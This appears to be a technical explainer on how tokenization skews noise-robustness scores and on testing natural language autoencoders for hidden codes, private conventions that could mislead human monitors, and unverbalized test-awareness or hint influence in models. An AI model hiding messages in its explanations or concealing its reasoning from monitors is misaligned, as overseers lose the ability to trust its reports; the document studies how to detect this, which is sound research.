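A language model gives each token a probability p, based on the tokens before it. The token's loss is −ln p, measured in nats, so an expected token costs little and a surprising one costs a lot. For a text of N tokens,

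total loss L = −Σ ln p(token i | earlier tokens)

loss per token = L / N

Chan and colleagues use this average. Suppose a model's tokenizer splits "The doctor left" into three tokens and "doctro" into doc, t, r, o, as before. The losses below are invented.

| Text | Loss of each token | Tokens | Total loss | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor left | 3, 6, 3 | 3 | 12 | 4.0 |
| The doctro left | 3, 7, 4, 2, 1, 4 | 6 | 21 | 3.5 |

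The misspelled text has a higher total loss than the clean text but a lower loss per token. This happens whenever the added loss per extra token is less than the clean text's average loss per token. Here the typo adds 9 nats and three tokens, or 3 nats per extra token, which is below the clean average of 4.

The same thing probably happened in GPT-2. The definition in the paper's appendix covers both clean and noisy sequences, but judging by the numbers, Chan and colleagues scored the noisy text itself. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so tokens drawn from it at random have an average loss of at least ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats, whatever the model predicts. A loss of 10.24 is plausible if half of the scored tokens are random, but it would be very strange for ordinary English, even after a garbled introduction.

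Random tokens therefore raise the average loss per token by construction. At a noise rate of 30 percent, they alone contribute at least 3.2 nats to it. Random characters come from a much smaller set of letters, digits and punctuation marks. If the set has 90 characters and a model gives each the same probability, the loss on a one-character token is ln 90, or 4.5 nats. As noise turns more of the text into one-character tokens, the average loss can fall while the total loss keeps rising.

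When character noise increased from 30 to 50 percent, the total loss rose if the token count grew by more than 7 percent, since 7.21 / 6.73 is 1.07. At 30 percent, character noise caused a higher total loss than token replacement if it increased the token count by more than 19 percent. Both increases in token count are very likely because most words were damaged, but the token counts are needed to confirm them.

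Tokenization may also distort output divergence. The appendix does not specify whether the edit distance counts characters or tokens. If it counts tokens, a misspelled word in the generated text can count several times. GPT-2 may generate such words because it is a base model, and Zheng and colleagues found that base models tend to continue misspelled-looking text in the same style.

### Bits per byte

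The usual correction is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text. *The Pile* (2021), the paper on a large collection of training text, gives the formula for bits per byte:

bits per byte = L / (B · ln 2) = (N / B) · (loss per token) / ln 2

B is the number of bytes, and dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. GPT-2 averages 0.293 tokens per byte on the Pile. At that ratio, its clean loss of 3.92 nats per token in the WikiText test would be 1.66 bits per byte. "The doctor left" has 15 bytes with either spelling, so the extra tokens created by the typo no longer lower the average, and the score rises from 1.15 to 2.02 bits per byte.

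*Objective vs. Search* (2026), a study of tokenizer design, recommends bits per byte for comparisons across tokenizers because the number of bytes in a text doesn't depend on the tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses it for the same reason. Perplexity, another common score, is the exponential of the loss per token, so it also depends on how many tokens the text is split into. *zip2zip* (2025) replaces it with byte-level perplexity, which averages the same total loss over bytes instead of tokens.

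However, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that bits per byte still depends on the tokenizer. They considered an untrained model that gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. Every token then costs log₂ V bits, so

bits per byte = (N / B) · log₂ V

With a larger vocabulary, each token is harder to predict, but the text contains fewer tokens. These effects don't cancel out, so an untrained model's score depends on vocabulary size even though the model has learned nothing. On English web text, it scores best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

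Their argument applies to noise tests too. With GPT-2's vocabulary size, an untrained model would score 3.1 bits per byte on the three tokens of "The doctor left" and 6.2 on the six tokens of the misspelled version. The typo appears to make the model's predictions worse, although the model hasn't learned to predict either text. Its loss per token is 10.8 nats for both. Using bits per byte prevents extra tokens from hiding damage, but the number of tokens still affects the score.

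The denominator is also stable only if the text stays the same length. Deleting words removes bytes, and random tokens may be longer or shorter than the ones they replace. Even with equal lengths, part of the loss on a noisy text comes from predicting the noise itself, and no model could avoid that part.

A better design adds noise only to the context and scores the same clean passage after it. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) uses this design to measure the value of context, removing information from earlier text and comparing the loss on the same target words. If the noise ends before the target and doesn't change the boundary between them, the scored tokens, and therefore N, are the same in both conditions, so their average loss can be compared directly.

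Low bits per byte doesn't guarantee good performance on a task. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared models that shared an architecture and training documents but used 85 different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte and task score was −0.30 on school arithmetic and +0.02 on a grammar test. A strong relation would give a correlation close to −1. A tester who wants to know whether noise harms performance on a task should therefore measure that performance directly.

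### Comparing models with different vocabularies

Loss per token is even harder to interpret when the models have different tokenizers. Chan and colleagues found that the average loss of the GPT-2 models was 0.592 nats higher than that of the Qwen models on clean text. With 5 percent of tokens replaced, the gap was 0.438 nats, so the noise had raised GPT-2's loss by 0.154 nats less than Qwen's. The increase was 0.860 nats smaller for GPT-2 at 30 percent and 1.302 nats smaller at 50 percent.

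Subtracting the clean loss removes the difference in starting points, but as Chan and colleagues point out, it doesn't make the units comparable. Qwen2.5's vocabulary is about three times as large as GPT-2's, so its minimum average loss on a random token is about 1.1 nats higher. This adds 0.33 nats to the minimum loss per token at a noise rate of 30 percent, and 0.55 at 50 percent. These are differences between lower bounds, not between measured losses, but they could account for a good part of Qwen's apparent weakness.

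*Ask a Local* (2025), which looks for false statements by comparing several models' perplexities, rescales each model's values to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the question. This assumes that the question is equally normal for all the models. A noise test could base the rescaling on a clean passage, because using the misspelled one would remove part of the noise's effect.

Multiple-choice scores can have the same artifact when the evaluation program chooses answers by probability. One common method adds up the log-probabilities of each option's tokens and picks the option with the highest total. Schaeffer and Koyejo note that an untrained model then favors the option with the fewest tokens. A typo in the correct option adds tokens and lowers its total, even if the model understands the misspelled text. Dividing by the number of characters doesn't help, since swapping two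 letters leaves that number unchanged. Dividing by the number of tokens can have the opposite effect, because fragments that are easy to predict raise the average. The simplest solution is to add no noise to the options, or to list them in the prompt and score only the letters A to D.

### When token 40 is no longer token 40

Researchers also measure noise inside a model, by comparing its activations for the clean and noisy texts. Chan and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables of activations from the same layer. Each row belongs to one token and each column to one dimension of the activation. If X and Y are the tables after subtracting the average of each column, then

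CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The product XᵀY pairs row 1 with row 1, row 2 with row 2 and so on. The score is therefore meaningful only if the two tables have the same number of rows and each pair of rows belongs together.

Re-segmentation misaligns the clean and noisy texts, so the layer comparison pairs activations for different words. If "doctor" becomes four tokens instead of one, every later token moves three places, and token 40 of the clean text becomes token 43 of the noisy one. At Chan and colleagues' lowest noise rate, 5 percent, roughly one word in five has a wrong letter. If each misspelling adds two tokens, the texts are about eight tokens apart after twenty words. Deleting words shifts later tokens in the other direction. In GPT-2, the shift can also change the activations themselves, because the model adds a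 different learned vector at each position.

Chan and colleagues cut all texts to 128 tokens, which makes the tables equal in size but doesn't line up the words. They found the lowest similarity under character noise and keyboard typos, while similarity stayed comparatively high when tokens were shuffled. Because a shuffle leaves every token outside its window in place, position mismatch alone could also produce this ranking. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their scores for typos, random words and synonyms mix position mismatch with the effect of the noise itself. Comparing the clean text with a copy of itself shifted by a few tokens would show how far mismatch alone lowers CKA.

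They also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. The estimate uses the distances from each activation to its two nearest neighbours in the same set, so it doesn't require paired texts, but it can still depend on which tokens the text contains. Character noise lowered the dimension in early layers, while random tokens raised it. This may be because character noise repeatedly produces the same short fragments, whereas random tokens come from the whole vocabulary.

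### Copying activations between texts

Position mismatch is a more serious problem for activation patching, an experiment that tests which parts of a model contribute to an answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. In the first, the model reads a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the program stores the model's activations. In the second, the model reads a corrupted prompt about the Colosseum. In the third, it reads the corrupted prompt again, but the program replaces one activation with the stored clean one. If the answer changes back to "Paris", the patched part of the model probably carries relevant information.

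If the program copies the stored activation from token 40 of the clean text into token 40 of a text whose tokens have shifted, it may insert information about the wrong word. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words with similar ones of the same token length, which avoids this problem. Their own reason for preferring this method is that the corrupted prompt is still the kind of text the model normally handles. The alternative they tested, adding random numbers to the token vectors, also keeps the positions but may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. The two methods sometimes identified different parts of the model as important.

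Chan and colleagues patched only texts with replaced or shuffled tokens. These are certain to keep the token count if the edited tokens go straight to the model, but not if the program first writes them out as text. For each of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, they measured how much of the damage patching repaired:

recovery = 100 · (patched score − noisy score) / (clean score − noisy score)

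Heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to had higher recovery. The rank correlation was 0.74 for replaced tokens and 0.60 for shuffled ones, with loss as the score. The experiment had to leave typos out, so it is still unknown whether the same heads help with them.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, also limited patching in pretrained models to noise that keeps the tokens aligned, namely replaced words and shuffled letters inside words. Shuffling letters often changes the token count, so only some misspellings meet this condition, and those misspellings may not be typical. Patching the damaged positions had the largest effect in the early layers. In later layers, the effect moved to undamaged positions and finally to the last token, where the model predicts its answer. They took most of their other measurements at that last token, which is the same in both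 prompts, so the comparison works even if the prompts differ in length.

### Bringing the positions back together

When the prompts follow a template, a program can match positions by meaning. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses fixed markers, amounts and dates as anchors and interpolates between them. If two anchors are at positions 10 and 14 in one prompt and at 10 and 20 in the other, position 12 in the first corresponds to 15 in the second. In a noise test, undamaged words could serve as anchors. The fragments of a misspelled word would still have no exact counterpart, so the tester could average the activations over each word.

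Padding the shorter prompt is another solution, but it changes the model's input. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) adds padding tokens to the left of each segment until both prompts have the same length. Because this can alter the answer, the procedure discards examples in which the padding shifts the model's output scores too far.

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, used a control that also separates spelling from token boundaries. If a typo turned "young" into the two tokens you and neg, they split the correctly spelled word into two tokens as well, y and oung. To find the individual units ("neurons") in a model that respond to typos, they calculated

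Δ = activation(typo) − max(activation(clean), activation(split))

A neuron that responds only to extra tokens does not score highly, because it also responds to the split word. Tsuji and colleagues then switched off the 0.5 percent of neurons with the highest Δ in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The model's accuracy at naming a word from a misspelled definition fell from 86 to 73 percent. Its accuracy on clean definitions also fell, from 100 to 84 percent, so the neurons evidently do more than repair typos. The matched split could also improve the layer comparisons in GPT-2, since it would show how much similarity falls when the number of tokens rises by the same amount without a misspelling.

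### The clean text needs the same spaces

Even with a suitable score, the reference text can be wrong. Software that deletes words usually tidies the white space too, so comparing its output with the raw text also measures the loss of double spaces, tabs and line breaks.

Tao and colleagues report that this mistake makes models appear to differ more in their response to missing words. One reason is that tokenizers treat white space differently. According to Altıntaş and colleagues, some reduce every run of spaces, tabs and line breaks to one space, so the raw and tidied texts give the same tokens. Others preserve white space and may give it separate tokens. The mistake then affects only some models, which looks like a difference in robustness. Its effect can be large on next-token probabilities at the end of a text, because a final space or line break changes which tokens are likely to follow.

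Running the deletion program on the clean text with the noise rate set to zero gives a matching reference, and with it Tao and colleagues' Jensen–Shannon curves start at exactly zero.

Spaces also affect scores for single words. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so the probability that the previous word has ended counts towards the next word's score. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-2 assigns a high probability to a comma after "room", but the sentence continues with a space and "turned". The usual calculation includes the low probability of the space in the score for "turned". The corrected calculation includes it in the score for "room" instead, which lowers the estimated difficulty of "turned".

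### Which scores work across tokenizations?

"Safe" in the table means that a change in token count or position does not distort the calculation. The model may still perform worse because of the new tokens.

| Score | Safe when tokens change? | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a written answer | yes | compare text, not token IDs |
| Multiple choice by letter | yes | keep the labels clean |
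| Multiple choice by answer probability | no, if the options contain noise | leave the options clean |
| Edit distance between outputs | only in characters or words | convert tokens to text first |
| Loss per token, perplexity | no | score the same clean passage after noisy context |
| Bits per byte | partly | use texts of equal byte length and give token counts |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of next-token probabilities | yes, within one model | give the clean text the same spacing |
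| Loss of a single word | no | add up its tokens and assign the space to the previous word |
| Layer similarity by position (CKA) | no | match words, or use a shared final token |
| Intrinsic dimension | partly | compare with correctly spelled text split into as many tokens |
| Activation patching | no | keep the token count or map the positions |
| Fraction of variance explained in a reconstructed activation | yes | keep the target activation fixed |

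## What does a noise test show about an explanation or report written by a model?

When typos in a model's written explanation lower a score, the reader evidently depends on the explanation's exact text. One possible reason is that the model that wrote it may have used particular words or spellings as a hidden code that a human would not notice. But typos also give the reader unfamiliar tokens and make some words unrecognizable, and either effect can lower the score without any hidden code. Typos alone would therefore be a poor way to look for one. In natural language autoencoders, rewriting the explanations has revealed little sign of a hidden code.

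### From activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method for describing a language model's activations in English. An NLA consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The activation verbalizer receives a single activation h in place of a token's vector and writes an explanation z, usually a few short paragraphs. The activation reconstructor reads only z and produces AR(z), an estimate of h. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes this as a round trip. Anthropic has used NLAs to audit models before release, for example to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so.

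The score for the round trip is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation, ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, and E is the average over many activations. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing h̄. Suppose the average squared distance from h̄ is 0.5. If the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. If typos in the explanations raise the error to 0.25, the FVE falls to 0.50. Because the activations stay the same, typos can lower the FVE only by changing what the reconstructor produces.

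The FVE can fall below 0. A reader that lacks information can predict the average and score 0, but a confident wrong reconstruction is farther from h than the average is. If noise pushes the FVE below 0, it has removed information and also led the reader to a wrong reconstruction.

Hidden codes are a realistic concern because a high FVE doesn't require readable text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for explanations that led to accurate reconstructions and penalize it for straying too far from its initial writing style. This raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalizers began to write garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

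The reconstructor also differs from the models in most typo experiments. It has only the layers up to the one that produced h, typically the first two thirds, and so fewer layers in which to piece together a misspelled word. Its estimate comes from the last token of a fixed prompt that surrounds the explanation. Typos don't change that token, and a few undamaged tokens always separate it from the explanation.

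### Rewriting without typos

To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote explanations in several ways and gave the new versions to the same reconstructor.

| Rewriting | What changes | Effect on FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the points | their order | small drop |
| Paraphrase | wording and sentence structure | small drop |
| Translate into French | almost every word | small drop |
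| Make coherent | contradictory claims disappear | large drop |
| Summarize in two or three sentences | most details disappear | large drop |

They concluded that there was little evidence of steganography, which means hiding information in innocent-looking text. The losses from shuffling, paraphrasing and translation did not grow during training. The losses from coherent rewriting and summaries may have grown, but these versions leave out information that the original states openly, so lower scores are expected.

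All five rewritings change whole words, sentences or points, and none introduces misspellings, so the results can't show how the reconstructor handles typos. They do limit what a typo test could reveal, because if a French version with hardly any of the original words scores nearly as well, the original choice of English words can't have carried much hidden information. But names, numbers and quotations often survive translation, and the explanations sometimes quote whole sentences from the text the model was processing.

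The effect of removing contradictions is harder to interpret, because the reconstructor does worse even though some of the removed claims are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted individual claims and found that losing a true claim generally did more harm than losing a false one, but that false claims related to the topic mattered more than unrelated ones. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a specific Korean chronicle that the text did not mention. A false detail like this can still openly convey the topic, but a human who takes it literally learns something untrue.

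Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the cost of rewording more closely, using a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 60 conversations. If z is the original explanation, z′ the altered one and u the explanation of a different activation, then

damage = angle between AR(z) and AR(z′) / angle between AR(z) and AR(u)

A damage score of 0 means that the reconstruction is unchanged, and 1 means that the altered text is as bad as an explanation of something else. Paraphrasing by a model outside the pair caused a median damage of only 0.021. Shuffling the words caused about seven times as much, 0.152, although it kept the same vocabulary.

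Denamganaï takes this as a sign that any private convention between the verbalizer and the reconstructor concerns word order. But word order also carries ordinary meaning in English, and scrambled sentences are unfamiliar to a reconstructor trained on fluent ones. Denamganaï also describes the test both as shuffling words and as shuffling tokens. If the program shuffled tokens and then wrote them out as text, part of the damage could be a tokenizer artifact.

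The median damage from paraphrases was low, but about 5 percent of them caused damage of more than 0.25, even though automatic checks had accepted them as equivalent to the original. A tester who paraphrases a single explanation and sees a large drop may have used one of these paraphrases, which Denamganaï could not recognize by reading the text.

A small drop in score can also be misleading, because reversing a claim sometimes barely lowers the score. In an audit by Dingeto, which Denamganaï describes, flipping one claim at a time lowered the normalized reconstruction score by 0.05 or more for only about 2 percent of the salient claims. If a paraphrase barely lowers the score, the reconstructor may be relying on the meaning, or it may be largely ignoring that part of the text. A tester can check which by making an edit of the same size that changes the meaning. Denamganaï found in this comparison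 that paraphrases lowered the score less than edits that changed the meaning, so the reconstructor does respond to meaning on average.

An experiment with a rhyming couplet also shows that meaning has some influence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an explanation suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end the second line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the scaled difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead.

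### Three reasons for a drop under typos

A misspelled explanation can lower the FVE in at least three ways:

- **Unfamiliar tokens.** The reconstructor learned from explanations that say "doctor". It has little or no experience with doc, t, r, o in this role, even if it could work out the word.
- **Lost meaning.** A typo can turn the year 1519 into 1579 or make a rare name unrecognizable. No reader could recover the original from the damaged word alone.
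- **Exact wording.** The verbalizer might write "physician" instead of "doctor" to signal something unrelated to medicine, and the reconstructor might have learned the signal. A typo could destroy it.

Only a signal in the exact wording could be a hidden code, but not every such signal is one. For example, a verbatim quotation depends on exact wording, but anyone can read it. The table shows how each cause would affect the score in a typo test and in four controls.

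| Test | Unfamiliar tokens | Lost meaning | Hidden code in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add typos | falls | falls | falls |
| Retokenize the unchanged text | falls | no change | falls only if the code depends on the tokens |
| Correct the typos before reading | recovers | recovers only in part | recovers if the same words return |
| Replace words with common synonyms | little change | little change | falls |
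| Give the clean text to a separately trained reader | little change | little change | falls |

Retokenization can't remove meaning from the text. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept most of its accuracy when its input was retokenized, but a shortened model that has learned to produce activations may react differently. A drop could mean that the model handles unfamiliar tokens badly, or that the text contained a code that depended on particular tokens. To tell these apart, the tester can also retokenize ordinary summaries by another author. Unfamiliar tokens should do similar harm to both kinds of text, whereas a code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor would exist only in the verbalizer's explanations.

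Correcting the spelling of the noisy explanation shows how much of the damage is reversible. It doesn't show whether the noise caused the damage by creating unfamiliar tokens or by disrupting a code in the choice of words, because a perfect correction would undo both. The tester should also run the correction on the clean explanation. If that explanation's score falls, the correction has removed something useful, perhaps an odd spelling that carried information.

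Quotations need special care in this control. One of the summaries that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for training quotes a passage that breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", in the middle of "Joseon". The broken word shows exactly where the original text stopped. A spelling program might complete it or change it to "Joe", and either correction would remove that information. When preparing paraphrases, Denamganaï replaced quotations with placeholders and put them back afterwards. A typo test could do the same, or report damage to quotations separately.

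Replacing words with synonyms tests the wording without adding misspellings, as long as the synonyms are common enough to be single tokens. This won't reveal a message encoded in the order of the points, but shuffling the points will.

In an invented example, an NLA has an FVE of 0.70 on clean explanations and 0.40 after typos. Retokenizing the clean text into as many pieces gives 0.62, replacing words with synonyms gives 0.68, and correcting the typos brings the score back to 0.66. New token boundaries alone therefore account for 0.08 of the loss, the choice of words for at most 0.02, and damage that the correction couldn't repair for 0.04, which together make up 0.14 of the 0.30 lost. The remaining 0.16 is recovered when the typos are corrected and isn't lost when words are only split, so it probably comes from wrong letters in broken words. FVE can therefore fall sharply under typos even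 when the explanations contain almost no hidden code.

Repetition also affects the result. The explanation about the couplet mentions "rabbit" more than ten times. At a character noise rate of 0.1, noise damages any one copy nearly half the time, but it damages all of ten copies only about once in 2,000 trials. A topic repeated throughout an explanation will therefore usually survive, while a detail that appears once often won't. This means a verbose explanation can seem robust because it repeats its main theme.

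### A code that leaves the score unchanged

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score on the original explanations can rule out a private language. Let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts, such as a rule that swaps "trademark" and "copyright" wherever they occur. Suppose the verbalizer applies σ to every explanation before handing it over, and the reconstructor reverses it before reading. The reconstruction is then

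AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

The relabelling cancels out, so the FVE is the same for every activation. But a human who reads "copyright" is misled, because the word now stands for trademarks. Denamganaï's companion result is that a monitor's success depends on how well its interpretation of the words matches the convention of the pair using them. A high FVE can't guarantee that match.

The proof applies to explanations as the verbalizer wrote them. Denamganaï points out that it doesn't cover scores on edited explanations, so a rewriting test can detect a convention that the clean score misses. An outside model that paraphrases the relabelled text will give "copyright" its normal meaning and may write "rights to a creative work". The reconstructor won't connect this phrase with trademarks, so its error should rise. Translating the text into French would have a similar effect.

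Typos are much less useful for detecting whether an NLA uses words with their ordinary meanings. A swapped letter damages "copyright" about as much as "trademark", so the score would fall by a similar amount whether or not the two words had traded meanings. A tester who relied on misspellings could therefore see the same large drop with or without a private vocabulary.

The proof shows that such conventions are possible, not that training produces them, so reconstruction and readability might still improve together in practice. However, Denamganaï cites an experiment in which an NLA initially trained on deliberately implausible explanations reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one. A judge model found only 0.7 percent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the normal one. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*,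 make the same distinction philosophically, arguing that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

### A reader from another model family

If a verbalizer and its reconstructor share a private code, a reader that wasn't trained with them should get less information from the explanations. Denamganaï tested this with the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B by giving each reconstructor the other family's explanations.

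Gemma's reconstructor can't rebuild a Qwen activation, because the two models use vectors of different lengths. Denamganaï therefore gave the readers a different task. For each conversation, they had to tell a short true description from up to eight false ones, in which a model had altered one or two claims. The reader converted both the explanation z and each description c into its own kind of vector and scored the description by their similarity:

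score(c) = cos(AR(z), AR(c))

The result is the share of false descriptions that score below the true one, averaged over conversations. Some false descriptions are recognizable without any evidence, because the editing leaves traces. To correct for this, Denamganaï repeated the test with explanations from the wrong conversations and used that result as a floor:

gain = (result − floor) / (1 − floor)

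A gain of 100 percent means the right explanation raises the reader from its floor to a perfect result. The table compares the gains of the reader that trained with the verbalizer and the reader from the other family. The paraphrased version of the test rewords only the true description.

| Explanations from | Own reader's advantage, original wording | Own reader's advantage, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
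| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.3 points (−7.4 to 6.8) | −5.3 points (−18.3 to 8.4) |
| Gemma-3-12B | +12.2 points (4.5 to 19.9) | −18.0 points (−31.9 to −4.8) |

The ranges are 95 percent intervals. For Qwen, the outside reader did as well as the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer, so there is no sign that a private code helped with this task. Gemma's own reader had a clear advantage with the original wording, which Denamganaï attributes to private conventions. The advantage reversed when the true description was paraphrased, because Gemma's own reader then fell below its floor. Denamganaï has no explanation for this.

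The two families also have different tokenizers, so the 12.2-point advantage in the Gemma result could combine the effects of a private convention, different tokens and a difference in the readers' general ability. The Qwen result is easier to interpret because the outside reader did equally well despite the change of tokenizer.

A better control would use a separately trained reader with the same tokenizer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs trained for one model also work on lightly fine-tuned descendants, with little loss of FVE. A tester could therefore train one NLA on the original model and another on a descendant, then give each reconstructor the other NLA's explanations. The tester could compare FVE directly on clean text and then on text with typos, because the vocabularies would match and the activations would be similar.

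Denamganaï also describes a test by Anurin in which one model's reconstructor was given explanations written by another model's verbalizer. This removed roughly 20 to 60 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning. For scale, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise the FVE of an NLA for Gemma-3-27B from 0.38 to 0.71, and losing 20 to 60 percent of that gain would lower the FVE by 0.07 to 0.20. So most of the information was available to another model's reconstructor, but the loss was larger than Denamganaï's Qwen result would suggest.

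The same experiments show how little detail some explanations contain. A language model that read only the NLA's explanation achieved a gain of 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma, compared with nearly 100 percent when it read the conversation itself with the original wording. Telling one conversation from another was much easier, with gains of 58 to 74 percent for most methods that used Qwen's explanations or activations. An explanation that mainly identifies the topic may pass a noise test because it has few fine distinctions for typos to destroy, and still be of little help to someone who needs to know which of two similar accounts is true.

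Adding noise to an explanation can't reveal information that the verbalizer left out. Denamganaï also gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with hints that sometimes changed its answer. A simple classifier could detect this influence from the activation, with an AUC of 0.73 on MMLU, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but none of the 465 explanations mentioned a hint.

### Oracles, graders and keyword searches

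Activation oracles produce another type of readout. They take an activation and a question about it, such as "What language is this text in?", and write an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several from their verbalizers and found that simple rewordings of the question shifted evaluation scores by about 10 percent in either direction. In one example, the two wordings were "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?"

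This sensitivity is not evidence of a code in the answers, because the rewording changes what the oracle reads before it answers. The two example questions also differ in meaning, since one suggests a motive. Adding typos to the question would test how the oracle responds to noisy input, while adding them to the answer would test how whoever or whatever reads it responds. The two tests could give quite different results for the same oracle.

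Even an NLA's explanation can have uses besides reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched explanations for the names of languages to study why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in other languages. At a character noise rate of 0.1, "Russian" stays intact only 48 percent of the time, so a program searching for the exact word would miss about half of its occurrences. The reconstructor might lose much less, because it can use the other words in the explanation.

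Anthropic used a language model to grade explanations for signs that the model being studied suspected a test. The grader agreed with human judgments on 97 percent of 186 explanations. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the whole transcript as positive if the grader flagged the explanation for any of them. By this measure, Anthropic reports that the model suspected a test on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1 percent of real conversations.

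The rule for combining the 50 judgments can hide or magnify the effect of typos. Suppose noise makes the grader miss 30 percent of the explanations it would otherwise flag. If errors are independent, a transcript with one flagged explanation still counts as positive 70 percent of the time, and a transcript with five does so 99.8 percent of the time. If most positive transcripts had several flagged explanations, the overall figure would barely change. But if noise made the grader wrongly flag 1 percent of explanations, about 39 percent of negative transcripts would become positive. A tester therefore needs the grader's judgments on single explanations as well as the final percentage.

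Noise tests are harder to interpret when applied to written reasoning, because the model usually goes on to use what it wrote. An NLA's explanation, as Denamganaï notes, doesn't influence the model it describes. If a tester misspells a model's reasoning halfway through a problem and lets the model continue, the model works through the remaining steps with the noise in its input. Unfamiliar tokens or an altered number could then cause a wrong final answer, so the error wouldn't prove that the original wording contained a hidden message.

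In an audit, the relevant reader of an explanation is the one that draws conclusions from it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether NLAs for Qwen3-8B help with tasks such as identifying when a book was written or detecting the influence of a misleading hint. Results on all their evaluations improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. By round 500, the reconstruction reward had risen further, but the explanations had become less useful for dating books and for revealing how the model solved mathematical problems. They suggest that training replaces information that helps little with reconstruction with information that raises the reward more.

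A noise test based on FVE gives the most weight to whatever helps the reconstructor. It could show a large loss when typos damage a quotation that an auditor doesn't need, or a small one when they remove the only clue to a book's age. A tester could measure the effect on the audit by misspelling the explanations and having the same judge date the books again. The tester could also vary the wording of the question, as Bazzani and Mossing did, so that no single phrasing decides the result. They asked Qwen3-8B for each hidden attribute in 32 ways, and for nearly every phrasing it answered more accurately from the NLA's explanations than from the original text.

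## How should character-level and token-level results be reported?

When a single robustness score pools typos and missing words, two written explanations can swap ranks just because the tester used more typos and fewer missing words. Reporting a separate score for each kind of noise prevents this, but the scores are comparable only if the tester also records how much each kind changed the words and the tokens. Few recent benchmarks both report separate scores and record these changes.

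### A ranking that depends on the share of typos

The figures in this example are invented. One reader reconstructs the same activations from two readouts, A and B, and the score is the fraction of variance explained. Readout A uses words of about four letters and mentions each detail once. Readout B uses technical words of about eight letters and repeats its details. The tester replaces 5 percent of the characters in one set of copies and deletes 20 percent of the words in another.

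| Noise | Readout A | Readout B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Typos | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Deleted words | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Typos hurt B more because a long word has more letters that can go wrong. Deletion hurts A more because a lost detail appears nowhere else in the text. If the tester averages the results for all the damaged copies, the average depends on how many of them contain typos.

| Share of copies with typos | Readout A | Readout B | Higher score |
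|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.57 | B |
| 40% | 0.54 | 0.54 | tie |
| 80% | 0.58 | 0.48 | A |

If t is A's lead under typos and d is B's lead under deletion, the two readouts tie when the share of typos is

s = d / (d + t)

Here that is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.15), or 40 percent. The ranking can reverse whenever one readout leads under character-level noise and the other leads under token-level noise. If the same readout leads under both, the mixture changes only the size of its lead.

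Rankings of real models also depend on the kind of noise. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) ranked six open-weight models on clean questions and again after changing the text, one kind of change at a time. The order changed in 63 percent of cases. That figure includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores, some of which would happen by chance. Without solved examples in the prompt, the rank correlation with the clean order was 0.87 to 0.91 after splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation, but 0.63 to 0.67 after adding quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.

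### How recent benchmarks pool noise

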